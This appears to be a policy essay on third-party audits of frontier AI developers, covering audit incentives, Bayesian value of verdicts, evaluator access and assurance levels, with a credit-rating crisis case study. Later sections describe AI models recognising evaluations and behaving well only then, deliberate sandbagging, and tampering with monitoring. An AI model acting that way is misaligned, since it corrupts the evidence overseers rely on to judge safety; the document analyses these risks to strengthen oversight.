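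Other changes make the results worse. If an outsider's approval lets the developer share the blame after an accident, L falls. If L is halved and the outsider catches half of all flaws, the developer's catch rate drops to 20%, and 40% of flaws get through. If the company loses its specialists, k rises. Doubling k would leave the developer catching only 40% of flaws, even after the outsider has gone. The two parties may also share blind spots. If the developer's effort is already down to 40% and it catches only flaws that the outsider would also catch, half of all flaws would get through.

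The result also depends on how the cost of effort rises. Suppose the cost is k·e⁴/4, which is low for basic care and high only for the last improvements, and suppose the developer would still catch 80% of flaws alone. With the same outsider, who catches half, the developer's rate falls only to about 63%. The outsider now helps slightly, because about 18% of flaws get through, compared with 20% when the developer works alone.

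Bunn found the same sensitivity in a well-known argument about guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards provide no protection at all. Bunn instead had each new guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then became far more effective than Sagan's ever did, and its effectiveness never collapsed. Bunn concluded that theory alone could not settle the matter and proposed collecting data from mock attacks. Models like these can show that an outside check might backfire, but not how often.

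The effort model also leaves out ways a check can backfire without any shirking. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists two more from Sagan's work: common-mode error, in which a single failure defeats several safeguards, and overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. For example, an AI developer might test as hard as ever but release a more dangerous system because outsiders had also tested it.

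The good result in the last row depends on a real penalty and on an outsider who can tell a sound assessment from one that only looks sound. A company with a veto over publication, as Anthropic had over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, can largely avoid public criticism, so F is whatever its own directors and staff would impose.

### When two people check the same thing

Experiments have tested one part of the model by measuring whether people do less when someone else has the same job. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only the team's performance to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked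 about as much as people working alone, and the teams did better than individuals.

Those partners worked at the same time, whereas an AI developer usually assesses a system before an outsider reviews its work. Cymek (2024) studied sequential checks in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 images for a rare target, in a task that resembled reading mammograms. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither reduced their effort. Teams found 71% of the targets, while solo workers found 40%.

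In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a highly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, so most of the gap between first and second inspectors came from first inspectors taking longer. When the marks stopped appearing in the last part of the test, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone. Teams again did much better than individuals.

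These results are more encouraging than the effort model. The developer usually checks first, and the first inspectors did not cut their effort in either experiment. But they had little to gain by cutting it. An AI company that did less checking could move staff to other work or launch ahead of a competitor, and a laboratory test of motivation cannot show whether a company would cut its effort for those gains.

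The outside reviewer is in the second position, especially when working mainly from the developer's report. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. Outside reviewers may therefore be least careful with the companies they respect most. If those companies also overestimate how careful the reviewers are, they could end up in the 56% row of the table.

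Reduced attention can be hard to see. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had checked the boards. The robot marked nearly 95% of the defects correctly but missed five near the end. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. An auditor who counted a developer's tests and staff hours could miss a similar decline in attention.

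Evidence from hospitals is less clear. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) summarises a 2020 review that found insufficient evidence that having two people check medication leads to fewer errors than having one. Second checks may still be useful. The summary distinguishes independent checks from those in which the first person shares information that can bias the second. A reviewer who starts from a developer's finished argument is not checking independently. The developer and reviewer could make their checks more independent by each recording their findings before comparing them, which would also show what each had missed.

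### When people have to justify their judgements

Research on accountability is relevant to the other half of the model, in which an outsider judges the developer's work. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. It reports that accountability has many desirable effects on individuals' decisions and behavior, but cautions that laboratory findings do not always carry over to public administration. Utrecht University's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability* describes a more realistic experiment, in which professional regulators judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability appeared to make them take more time, recall information more accurately and be less biased toward what they had seen last.

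Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability for decades, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps only when it applies before people have made up their minds, and when they respect the people they answer to, do not know those people's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Reviews of AI companies meet these conditions only in part. Developers may well respect METR, but METR has published its recommendations for assessing loss-of-control risks, so a company can work out much of what its reviewers want to read. Timing is a bigger problem, because by the time an outsider reads a finished risk report, the company has concluded that the risk is low and may be using the model. Its staff then have strong reasons to look for better arguments for that conclusion. Involving outsiders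 while staff are still designing the tests could avoid this, and the Frontier Model Forum also considers reviews of testing methods most valuable at that stage.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses intelligence analysts, whose work is much like risk assessment. Accountability can make people's probability estimates more accurate and lead them to take contrary evidence more seriously. It can also make them defensive and more committed to a failing course. The effect depends largely on whether people answer for how they reached a judgement or for whether it proved correct. Accountability for method can become a ritual in which analysts focus on looking rigorous. Similarly, *Do the Right Thing* found that managers sometimes emphasised information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

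Accountability for results also has problems. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses required earnings to rise every year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth at the company's expense. AI catastrophes are also rare enough that a developer with a poor risk assessment could look right for years. Outsiders therefore have to judge the developer's method, and the main danger then is that following the method becomes a ritual. Developers could still make smaller predictions that outsiders can check soon after, such as how often a hired attacker will get past their monitors.

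### When auditors can rely on a company's own auditors

Many large companies have long employed internal auditors and had an outside firm audit their accounts. Bame-Aldred, Brandon and colleagues (2013), in *A Summary of Research on External Auditor Reliance*, explain that a 2007 US auditing standard lets external auditors rely on internal auditors' work if it meets certain criteria and using it would be efficient. External auditors may therefore do less because of the internal auditors, the reverse of what happens in the effort model.

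*The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* examined the working papers of one of the four largest accounting firms. After allowing for the risk of errors in the accounts, it found that when external auditors relied more on internal audit, they moved some of their work from the end of the year to earlier months, but did not change the kind or amount of work they did. At that firm, at least, permission to substitute internal audit for some of their own work did not lead external auditors to do less. The finding leaves open whether companies spend less on internal audit because an outside firm will check the accounts anyway.

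The standard could even encourage companies to spend more on internal auditing, since a company with good internal auditors might hope for a cheaper external audit. AI assessors could create a similar incentive by reserving their most intrusive tests for developers whose own risk assessment was weak, but they would first have to identify those developers. Even in financial auditing, *External Auditors' Evaluation of the Internal Audit Function* uses the phrase "mixed and inconclusive" to describe the research on how outsiders judge the strength of a client's internal audit. Assessors of frontier AI also lack an agreed standard to judge by.

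## When does an outside verdict tell us anything?

A pass from an outside auditor is evidence of safety only if unsafe systems pass less often than safe ones. If both pass equally often, a pass gives nobody a reason to trust the system more, however respected the auditor is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of being unsafe after a pass = odds before × (share of unsafe systems that pass ÷ share of safe systems that pass)

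Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that an auditor passes 95% of the safe ones and 50% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 855 safe ones and 50 unsafe ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50 in 905 chance of being unsafe, or about 5.5%. That is a little over half the original 10%, but a customer who needs the risk to be below 1% would have to find an auditor who passes fewer than 9% of unsafe systems.

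A fail from the same auditor is much stronger evidence than a pass. Of the 95 systems that fail, 50 are unsafe, so a fail raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to 53%. An auditor of this quality therefore loses much of its value if it cannot publish its fails.

A published pass is weaker evidence of safety if the developer can choose which verdict to publish. Suppose it hires three such auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one pass. An unsafe system has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one pass from the three, and a safe system is almost certain to get one. The published pass therefore leaves an 8.9% chance that the system is unsafe, which is little better than no audit. If the developer had to publish all the verdicts from the same three audits and all were passes, the chance would be only 1.6%.

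We also learn more from an outside verdict when the auditor's tests are independent of the developer's. Suppose the system has already passed developer tests that are as good as the auditor's, leaving a 5.5% chance that it is unsafe. A pass from an auditor who uses different tests, and whose mistakes are independent of the developer's, would lower that chance to 3.0%. An auditor who reruns the developer's tests will mostly get the same results, so the figure will stay close to 5.5%. A rerun can still show that the company reported its results honestly, but it won't reveal dangers that the tests cannot detect. It also doesn't provide the "robust methodological independence" that the Frontier Model Forum counts among the benefits of outside assessment.

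### Why certifiers reveal so little

Readers can judge how much a pass tells them only if they know roughly how often the auditor passes unsafe systems. Economic theory suggests that certifiers often benefit from withholding information. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modeled a certifier that learns a seller's private information and chooses how much of it to disclose. In a class of such settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. This is because buyers assume the worst of a seller without a certificate, so sellers will pay even for one that reveals little.

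Lizzeri's result relies on the strong assumptions that the certifier commits to a disclosure rule and keeps to it, that buyers draw the right conclusions, and that sellers cannot change the quality of what they sell. If sellers could improve their product, a certifier that revealed almost nothing would give them almost no reason to. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

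*Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives the expected energy use and cost. Certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

Silence is hard to interpret when certification is voluntary. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) showed that a profit-maximising certifier will design its service so that only some sellers learn the quality of their own goods. A seller who discloses nothing may therefore be withholding a bad result or have no result to disclose. Suppose that half of all developers hire the auditor from the opening example and publish only passes. A developer that publishes nothing then has a 13.7% chance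 of having an unsafe system, compared with 53% if it had published a fail.

### Shopping for a verdict

The example with three auditors assumed that each reported honestly. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modeled rating agencies that may also inflate their ratings. An agency gets an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good and proposes a rating, which the issuer sees before deciding whether to pay the agency to publish it. Some investors understand these incentives, while others trust the rating, perhaps because they are fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out. An agency's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults.

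A second rating agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, and for a broad range of assumptions the market works less efficiently with two agencies than with one. Agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting, when a default would damage the agency's reputation less, and when the issuer is a large or repeat customer. Better rating methods do not reliably reduce this inflation, because they make an inflated rating easier to expose but also more valuable to the agency.

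Shopping for ratings can mislead people even if no agency inflates its ratings. Bolton and colleagues describe work by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), who assumed that agencies report truthfully and that some investors are naive. The noisier the agencies' information, the more their ratings differ and the more an issuer gains by picking the best one. Evaluations of frontier AI are noisy, so developers could benefit from picking the most favorable of several honest assessments.

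Competition among raters looks better when buyers can see every rating. In a model by Bizzotto, a low rating makes a high rating for the same security look suspicious, so buyers who can compare independent ratings are better informed. More assessors therefore help if readers can see where they disagree, but may do harm if the developer can hide the disagreement. Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure of every rating an agency produces, because paying agencies upfront would remove their incentive to inflate ratings but would not stop issuers from shopping for a favorable one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent AI developers from shopping for lenient auditors.

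Customers who read only the verdict on an AI system are like the trusting investors, except that they know less than investors do about what the verdict covers. What it covers depends first on what the assessor could see.

### What the assessor can see

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but does not define the term. It mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels that they believe correspond to these phrases.

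| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box: send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
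| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box: full internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous capability. If evaluators can test only the public product, its safeguards may block them, and usage limits may leave them with too few results to be statistically meaningful. Black-box access before release is better if the company also provides a version that does not refuse harmful requests and lets evaluators switch off its filters. They can then estimate how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. Access to the model's internal state lets them look for weaknesses more effectively than they could with prompts alone. Knowing how the company ran its own tests helps them find what it overlooked.

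Researchers do not yet agree on what the access labels mean. Charnock and colleagues treat further training of a model as white-box access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, but place further training at AL2. They also reserve unabridged chains of thought for AL2, while Charnock and colleagues say black-box evaluators may sometimes see chains of thought. A list of the assessor's actual permissions would therefore be more useful to readers than the label "AL2 access", which doesn't establish what the assessor could do.

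An auditor with deep access to one model can still reach a misleading verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole from a part. An auditor might correctly find that the public product is well controlled, while staff use an internal tool with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Safe components can also become dangerous when combined, for example when software links a model to tools and lets it work for hours. A company may also protect its public interface well but store its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, less securely. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to cover a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how its managers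 make decisions.

### The security objection

The developers' main argument against deep access is that it creates new ways to steal or misuse a model. An evaluator who can inspect the safeguards learns how to get around them, and a version that never refuses would be useful to a criminal. Even grey-box access has risks, because researchers have used the probabilities a model returns to work out details of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers could also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

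Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, identified seven security risks after workshops and consultations with 39 experts: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised login details, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The theft of METR's access key shows that compromised login details are a real risk.

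Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak sensitive material, and note that other industries already give outsiders controlled access to such material. Companies can limit each evaluator to what the work requires, record what they open, let them read the most sensitive documents only on site, and give them temporary accounts that close automatically. Evaluators can run some grey-box and white-box tests through an interface without holding a copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues add the example of "clean teams" in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

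OpenMined, which develops software for working on private data, worked with Anthropic and UK AISI to test a system that let the developer and the evaluator keep their material hidden from each other. The test used secure areas of Nvidia chips and covered only small models that were not in commercial use. Such tools still need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large models.

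These replies weaken the security objection but do not eliminate it, because every safeguard takes staff time and a company may not have people who know how to set it up. The objection applies mainly to the weights, the safeguards and the versions that never refuse. Records of a release decision, or interviews with the staff who made it, may be commercially sensitive, but nobody could use them to copy a model, so a developer that cites security to withhold them too needs a different argument.

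### Time and skill

Evaluators have often had days for work that needs weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. With more than 20 working days, evaluators could design tests for the specific model, fix faults in them and run them again. They could also check alarming results, which would reduce false positives. Longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

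Evaluators' skill matters because a dangerous model can appear harmless if elicitation is done badly. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, with better prompts, extra tools or further training. Few organisations have all the skills needed to judge biological risks, computer security and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hire specialists, and that a new body accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

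Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on an auditor's access, time and methods. The levels describe how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, so a high level could in principle accompany a finding that a company's safeguards are poor. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
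| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; failures to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
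| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In terms of Bayes' rule, the column on what auditors can miss lists the kinds of unsafe system that would still pass. At AAL-1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and rerun a sample of the company's tests, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity. AAL-4 is meant for tasks such as checking an agreement between the United States and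 China, and would involve surprise inspections and several independent teams.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, but they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, if enough investment began soon. Actual arrangements don't fit the levels neatly. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would count as AAL-1 by length, but Transluce may also examine safety case documents, which belong to AAL-2.

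### A standard to judge against

A verdict is easier to interpret if readers know what the assessor required. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, were written mainly for narrow systems. Brundage and colleagues found that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers dangers such as addiction to AI or AI's role in self-harm. A developer could therefore pass an audit against either law without anyone checking for those dangers.

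Evaluators have made more progress on standards for their own conduct. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members assess AI systems, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has explained how it applies AEF-1 to its own assessments of models:

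- It asks for the model as the company plans to release it and for a version without safety filters. If it considers its access insufficient, it states this in its public report.
- It discloses its funding and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its reports.
- It explains which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and on which versions of the model.
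- It removes dangerous or confidential material, but developers cannot use this to hide poor results.

AEF-1 concerns the conditions under which evaluators work. It does not define how safe a model must be, so an evaluator could follow it perfectly and still use weak tests.

Governments are trying to improve the quality of tests. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued guidance for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. The UK's AISI expects agreement among them to make evaluations easier to compare, which would help readers who face conflicting verdicts.

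A standard published in detail is easier to game. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this in audits of recommender systems, which select what people see on online platforms. In one artificial example, software scores each item for how harmful it looks, and the platform passes if the average score of what it shows is at most 0.20. One harmful item has a reworded version that scores 0.10, so a platform that showed only that version would pass the audit even though all its content was harmful.

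Burnat and Davidson's solution is to give every version of an item the highest score that any equivalent version receives. In the example, every harmful item then scores at least 0.85, so a platform that passes can show at most 23.5% harmful content (0.20 ÷ 0.85). The method works only if the auditor has correctly identified the equivalent versions beforehand, and Burnat and Davidson tested it on simulated data. An auditor of an AI model could similarly ask a dangerous question in many ways and judge the model by its worst answer.

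SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and compares a model's results on them with its results on the rest. A model that does much better on the questions outsiders have seen may have learned those questions. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot train a model to do better on particular questions.

### Freedom to publish bad news

If a developer can block a critical report, readers learn less from a favourable one, because they would never have seen a critical one. In the opening example, a fail is the most informative result the auditor can produce, and a veto would let the developer suppress it. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer cannot present the findings out of context. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its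 conclusions.

SecureBio applies those principles to its assessments of models, but Anthropic had a veto over SecureBio's review of the February risk report. An organisation's rights may be stronger in one project than in another, so readers have to check the terms each time.

Developers also need a chance to respond. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and expect them to fix some problems before an audit appears. These fixes make the system safer, but a report that describes only the repaired system doesn't show how many problems the company had missed. Readers would learn more about the company's own risk assessment if auditors published both their initial findings and what had changed by the end.

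### When a verdict expires

Even an accurate verdict loses value as the system changes. Suppose a system has passed the audit in the opening example, and each later update has a 2% chance of making a safe system unsafe. After three updates, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 11%, which is higher than before the audit.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can considerably change the danger a model poses without changing the model itself, by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or altering the instructions it receives before each conversation. An auditor may also have tested a configuration that the company never used with customers. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the model they tested and the model in use to confirm that they match.

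Because repeating a full audit after every change would be impractical, Brundage and colleagues want the timing to depend on how fast each part of the company changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, carry out extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change from day to day. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders also need continued access to older models, because nobody can repeat a test on a model the company has withdrawn.

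### Models that recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. Few other products pose this problem, though Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

An audit's verdict can become much less informative if unsafe systems recognise the audit and behave well throughout. In the opening example, half of all unsafe systems pass. If each unsafe system also has a 50% chance of recognising the audit, three quarters of them pass, and the chance that a system that passes is unsafe rises from 5.5% to 8.1%. If every unsafe system recognised the audit, all of them would pass while 5% of safe ones still failed. The chance would then be 10.5%, and a pass would be slight evidence that the system is unsafe.

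The small average differences that Transluce found when the user appeared to work at an AI lab would probably change few verdicts. A model that deliberately hid something would be a much bigger problem, but an average over ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how often that happens.

Evaluation awareness affects some tests more than others. A test of whether filters block a dangerous answer depends less on the model's cooperation than a test of whether the model would deceive its users does. A model can undermine capability tests by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who can train the model further may be able to recover abilities it did not show at first.

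Assessors can try to make tests harder for a model to recognise. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments that imitate realistic use and prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. Reading the model's chain of thought can also help evaluators tell a refusal or a poor effort from a real limit on its abilities, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. At AAL-2, auditors would therefore also use access to the model's internals to investigate sandbagging. Assessors with only black-box access cannot do this, so their verdicts depend more on how realistic the tests were.

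## What happened when investors and regulators relied on credit ratings?

A credit rating is an outside opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with triple-A as the highest grade. From 2000 to 2007 Moody's, one of the three big American rating agencies, rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A. Only six private companies in the United States held that rating in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crash. The Commission concluded that investors had relied on the agencies "often blindly".

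### What a rating claims

Of the three big credit rating agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch mainly grade the chance of default, while Moody's grades the expected loss, which also depends on how much lenders would get back. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired a Senate investigation of the financial crisis, put the historical expected loss on triple-A investments at under 0.05% (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010).

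A rating does not measure whether an investor could sell the security quickly at a good price. Mayer (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs*, reports that Mary Schapiro, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), admitted regulators had wrongly assumed triple-A securities would stay easy to sell. A rating also does not show when a default is likely. Two bonds can deserve the same rating even if one might fail at any time and the other would fail only in a deep recession, when its owner could least afford the loss.

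### How a grade came to count as an assessment

John Moody began selling ratings to investors in 1909. In the early 1970s the rating agencies switched to an issuer-pays model, charging the borrowers whose debt they rated, according to a history published by the Mercatus Center. Photocopiers probably contributed to the switch, since investors could now copy a rating manual instead of buying one. Levin compared this model to a court case in which one of the parties pays the judge.

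In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. Insurance and pension regulators later wrote similar rules. In 1975 the SEC tied the capital that securities firms had to hold to ratings, and designated Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the agencies whose ratings counted. It admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years and never explained its criteria. By the end of 2000, mergers had reduced the group to the original three.

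Credit ratings also affected how much capital banks needed. A bank that held $100 of ordinary mortgages had to fund at least $4 with its own capital. Under a 2001 rule, $100 of triple-A securities backed by similar mortgages required only $1.60. A bank could therefore cut its required capital by 60% by swapping loans for triple-A securities, even if the borrowers were no more likely to repay.

White (2010), in *Markets*, describes these rules as regulators outsourcing their judgements to the agencies, and argues that they virtually guaranteed that the agencies' mistakes would have serious consequences. On this view the issuer-pays model is a lesser problem, since it had operated for more than thirty years without a disaster on this scale. But for most of that time the agencies rated the bonds of thousands of companies and cities, few of which provided much of an agency's income, whereas a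 handful of banks brought them most of the mortgage business.

### How the agencies rated mortgage securities

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. Owners of the senior tranches get their money first, and owners of the lowest tranche bear the first losses. Rating agencies gave a triple-A rating to 80–95% of a typical deal in subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. They reasoned that the lower tranches would absorb any likely losses.

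Those lower tranches, many of them graded BBB, were hard to sell. Banks bought them from many deals, pooled them again and cut the new pool into tranches, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, about 80% of a typical CDO received a triple-A rating even though the CDO consisted mostly of lower-rated tranches.

That could be reasonable if the BBB securities were unlikely to default together. Suppose a CDO holds ten equal-sized securities, each becomes worthless if it defaults, and the lower tranches absorb the first three defaults. The senior tranche then loses money only if at least four securities default.

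| Assumption | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| Each security has a 5% chance of default, independent of the others | 0.1% |
| Each has a 10% chance, independent of the others | 1.3% |
| Each has a 5% chance overall, but 32% in a housing slump and 2% otherwise; a slump has a 10% chance | 4.0% |
| Each has a 5% chance, and all default together or not at all | 5.0% |

If a housing slump can hit every security at once, the senior tranche becomes about forty times as risky even though each security is no riskier on its own, so an analyst who checked them one at a time would miss the increase. Underestimating each security's risk is also a much more serious error than it is with an ordinary bond, because doubling that risk makes the senior tranche about twelve times as likely to lose money.

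Moody's had weak evidence for both estimates. It based each security's chance of default on the grades its own mortgage team had already given. It did not examine the underlying mortgages, so any mistake in those grades passed into the CDO's rating. Subprime securities had too short a history to show how often they defaulted together, so Moody's asked its analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. Gary Witt, a former Moody's managing director, told the Commission that the company "made them up", referring to these estimates of how closely related the securities were.

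In 2005 Moody's adopted a new method based on data from twenty years in which house prices had risen and few borrowers had fallen behind. Under this method, Moody's assumed that two mortgage securities were less likely to fail together than two securities backed by car loans or credit cards. Witt had also wanted to test some CDO ratings against the securities they contained. His superiors agreed, but a contractual dispute prevented him from buying the software he needed. In late 2008 Moody's replaced its main assumption with a correlation two to three times as high.

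Few people at the agencies had time to question the method. The number of CDOs that Moody's rated rose from 220 in 2004 to 749 in 2006, and staff numbers did not keep up. Banks hired away many Moody's analysts, who then brought deals to their former colleagues. The Commission found that agencies were under pressure to give favourable ratings because issuers could take their business to another agency. Insurance Journal (2011) reports an internal S&P email that compared the agencies' attitude towards their biggest clients to Stockholm syndrome. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's employee, told the Commission in *Statement of Richard Michalek* that the failures were unsurprising, given the incentives that capable people faced.

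### Who stopped checking

Some early buyers did their own analysis. In the 1990s, insurance companies and other informed institutions bought many of these securities, and the specialist insurers that guaranteed the bonds also examined the deals. CDO managers, whose fees grew with the amount they bought, then bid up the price of the BBB tranches until traditional investors left the market. The new buyers knew more about derivatives than about mortgages. Ratings thus replaced investors' own analysis partly because the buyers changed, which did not require any individual investor to become careless.

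Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the Commission that steady ratings had lulled him and many investors into a sense of comfort. He saw his job as building structures that the agencies would approve and investors would buy. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models used the right assumptions. In the small print of their marketing documents, sellers encouraged buyers to do their own checks, and the same documents cited figures from Moody's or S&P on how stable the ratings were.

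Banks that created CDOs kept large amounts of the supposedly safest tranches and took some of the biggest losses. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. Many of the banks' managers believed the ratings, even though the banks had paid for them and helped shape the products to earn them.

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) provides the best evidence that in-house assessment made a difference. Seven regulators from five countries compared eleven large banks and securities firms, using a questionnaire and meetings with senior managers. The firms that fared better in 2007 had been sceptical of ratings on complex securities and had built their own teams to examine the underlying assets. Some of these firms spotted the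 main risks by mid-2006, when reducing their exposure was still affordable. Other firms "relied too passively" on rating agencies and pricing services, and kept valuing senior CDO tranches at close to full price as the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

The comparison covers few firms, and the regulators made it after they knew who had lost money. The sceptical firms were also better at sharing information and managing their cash, so scepticism about ratings may explain only part of their success. Still, the firms that relied on ratings could have assessed these securities themselves, because they had sophisticated methods for judging credit risk in their other businesses.

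A firm could also depend on ratings without noticing. Most of the eleven firms calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose in a bad period. Some used agency ratings in that calculation, for instance by assuming that a triple-A CDO would be as stable as a triple-A corporate bond. Managers then saw a number from their firm's own model, although the most important judgement in it came from a rating agency.

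Letting firms use their own models did not solve the problem either. In 2004 the SEC allowed the largest investment banks to calculate their required capital with internal models instead of the older rules based on asset classes and ratings. The SEC expected the change to cut capital charges by about 40%. Like issuers who wanted high ratings, these banks had an interest in calculating a low requirement.

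### Downgrades and losses

Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds of mortgage securities in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Commission reports that 20% of American CDO securities were downgraded in 2007 and 91% in 2008. Levin said that 93% of the subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and originally rated triple-A had fallen to junk status by April 2010, as had 91% of those issued in 2007.

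The rules made matters worse, because institutions that could hold only investment-grade securities had to sell any that lost that grade. Investors who assess securities themselves usually change their minds at different times, but a legal requirement tied to the same grade makes them sell together, which pushes down the price even for owners who could have waited.

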